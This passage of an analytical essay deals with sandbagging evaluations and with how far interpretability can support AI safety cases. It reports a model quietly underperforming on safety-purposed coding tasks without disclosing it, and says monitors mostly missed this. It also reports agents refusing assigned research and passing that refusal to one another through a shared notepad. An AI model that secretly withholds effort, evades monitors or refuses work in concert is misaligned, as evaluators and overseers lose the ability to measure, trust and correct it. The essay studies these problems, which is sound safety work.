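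Someone who had seen only the safety version would have put the model's ability at 10%. The other version shows that the model could reach at least 16%, and it might do better with other prompts or further training. As with Firestone's infants, the failure comes from something other than a lack of competence, in this case the stated purpose of the work, which doesn't affect how hard the code is to write.

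None of the three auxiliary factors that Millière and Rathkopf list fits this case well. The tasks were matched, so the difference is hard to attribute to task demands or to a lack of computation, and nothing indicates that memorized answers interfered. The low score reflects a disposition that hides a competence. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. It says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, which included teaching models to evade monitors. But the model did worse work without saying so, which is a problem for an evaluator.

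Something similar happened at Anthropic, but there the agents left a written explanation. According to IT之家, researchers assigned several agents to look for training data that would cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably not flag. After three days, a supervisor noticed slow progress. One agent had written in a shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others had then also refused to continue. Without the notepad, the slow progress could have looked like a lack of ability.

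OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra also weaken one of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered it unlikely that the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on mathematics and programming tests, because training had rewarded it for doing well on such tasks. It conceded that sandbagging is harder to rule out on tests of sabotage. But OpenAI's matched tasks were coding tasks, and the gap between the two versions grew during reinforcement learning. Good performance in training therefore doesn't guarantee full effort when the same kind of work has a different purpose. Anthropic can't rule out sandbagging by Claude just by pointing to its training, although one model from another company doesn't show that Claude sandbags.

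It also matters for the pathway that Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does many pieces of safety research slightly badly. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on the model's lack of propensity to sandbag when it dismissed this pathway, and rated monitoring as only a weak protection. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, so the same argument about that model would have had to rely mostly on a claim about its disposition, and that claim would have been false.

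OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the gap, but an intervention on the model's activity could still help. If suppressing some direction raised the safety score to 16% without supplying any solutions, that would show the model already had the ability. A score that stayed at 10% would not show that the ability was missing, because the researchers might have chosen the wrong direction.

### How much to rely on interpretability

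The most ambitious hope is to list everything a network computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggested that if researchers could identify all of a model's features, they might be able to show that it will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. A complete list would rule out the possibility that researchers had missed a mechanism.

Such a list would have to be complete and correctly labelled. Bushnaq and colleagues' description of a very small language model lost a noticeable part of the model's performance. Researchers would also have to know which combinations of features are dangerous, since GPT-2 uses some of the same heads in different procedures for identifying indirect objects. Such a list may be possible in principle, but no safety case for a current model can use one.

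Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers should not expect such assurance. The tools are imprecise, their results are hard to check against a known truth, and researchers can't easily show that they have missed nothing. Nanda recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several, because a deceptive model could pass behavioural tests too. Anthropic's February report is consistent with this advice, since its conclusion would still stand if the interpretability investigation had missed something.

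Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, turned this scepticism into a research policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on tasks whose results can be checked, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. Researchers searching for hidden goals would follow this advice by reporting how often their method finds planted goals and whether it does better than just questioning the model.

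People who still want complete explanations can reply that a detection rate has the same weakness as 3,000 clean prompts. The rate holds for flaws like the planted ones, but a dangerous goal that arose on its own might be of a different kind. Understanding the mechanism is supposed to justify conclusions about untested cases. Barez and colleagues call for mechanistic methods for the same reason in their survey, but the need for such methods doesn't make the existing ones reliable.

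Anthropic still wants interpretability to inform its decisions. Its safety policy, as thezvi quotes it, calls for alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" by the time its models could greatly speed up AI research. It also calls for adversarial tests of the auditing methods. If the results of such tests showed how many well-hidden goals investigators found with and without access to the model's internals, we could start to estimate how much an interpretability search that finds no problems adds to a clean behavioural record.
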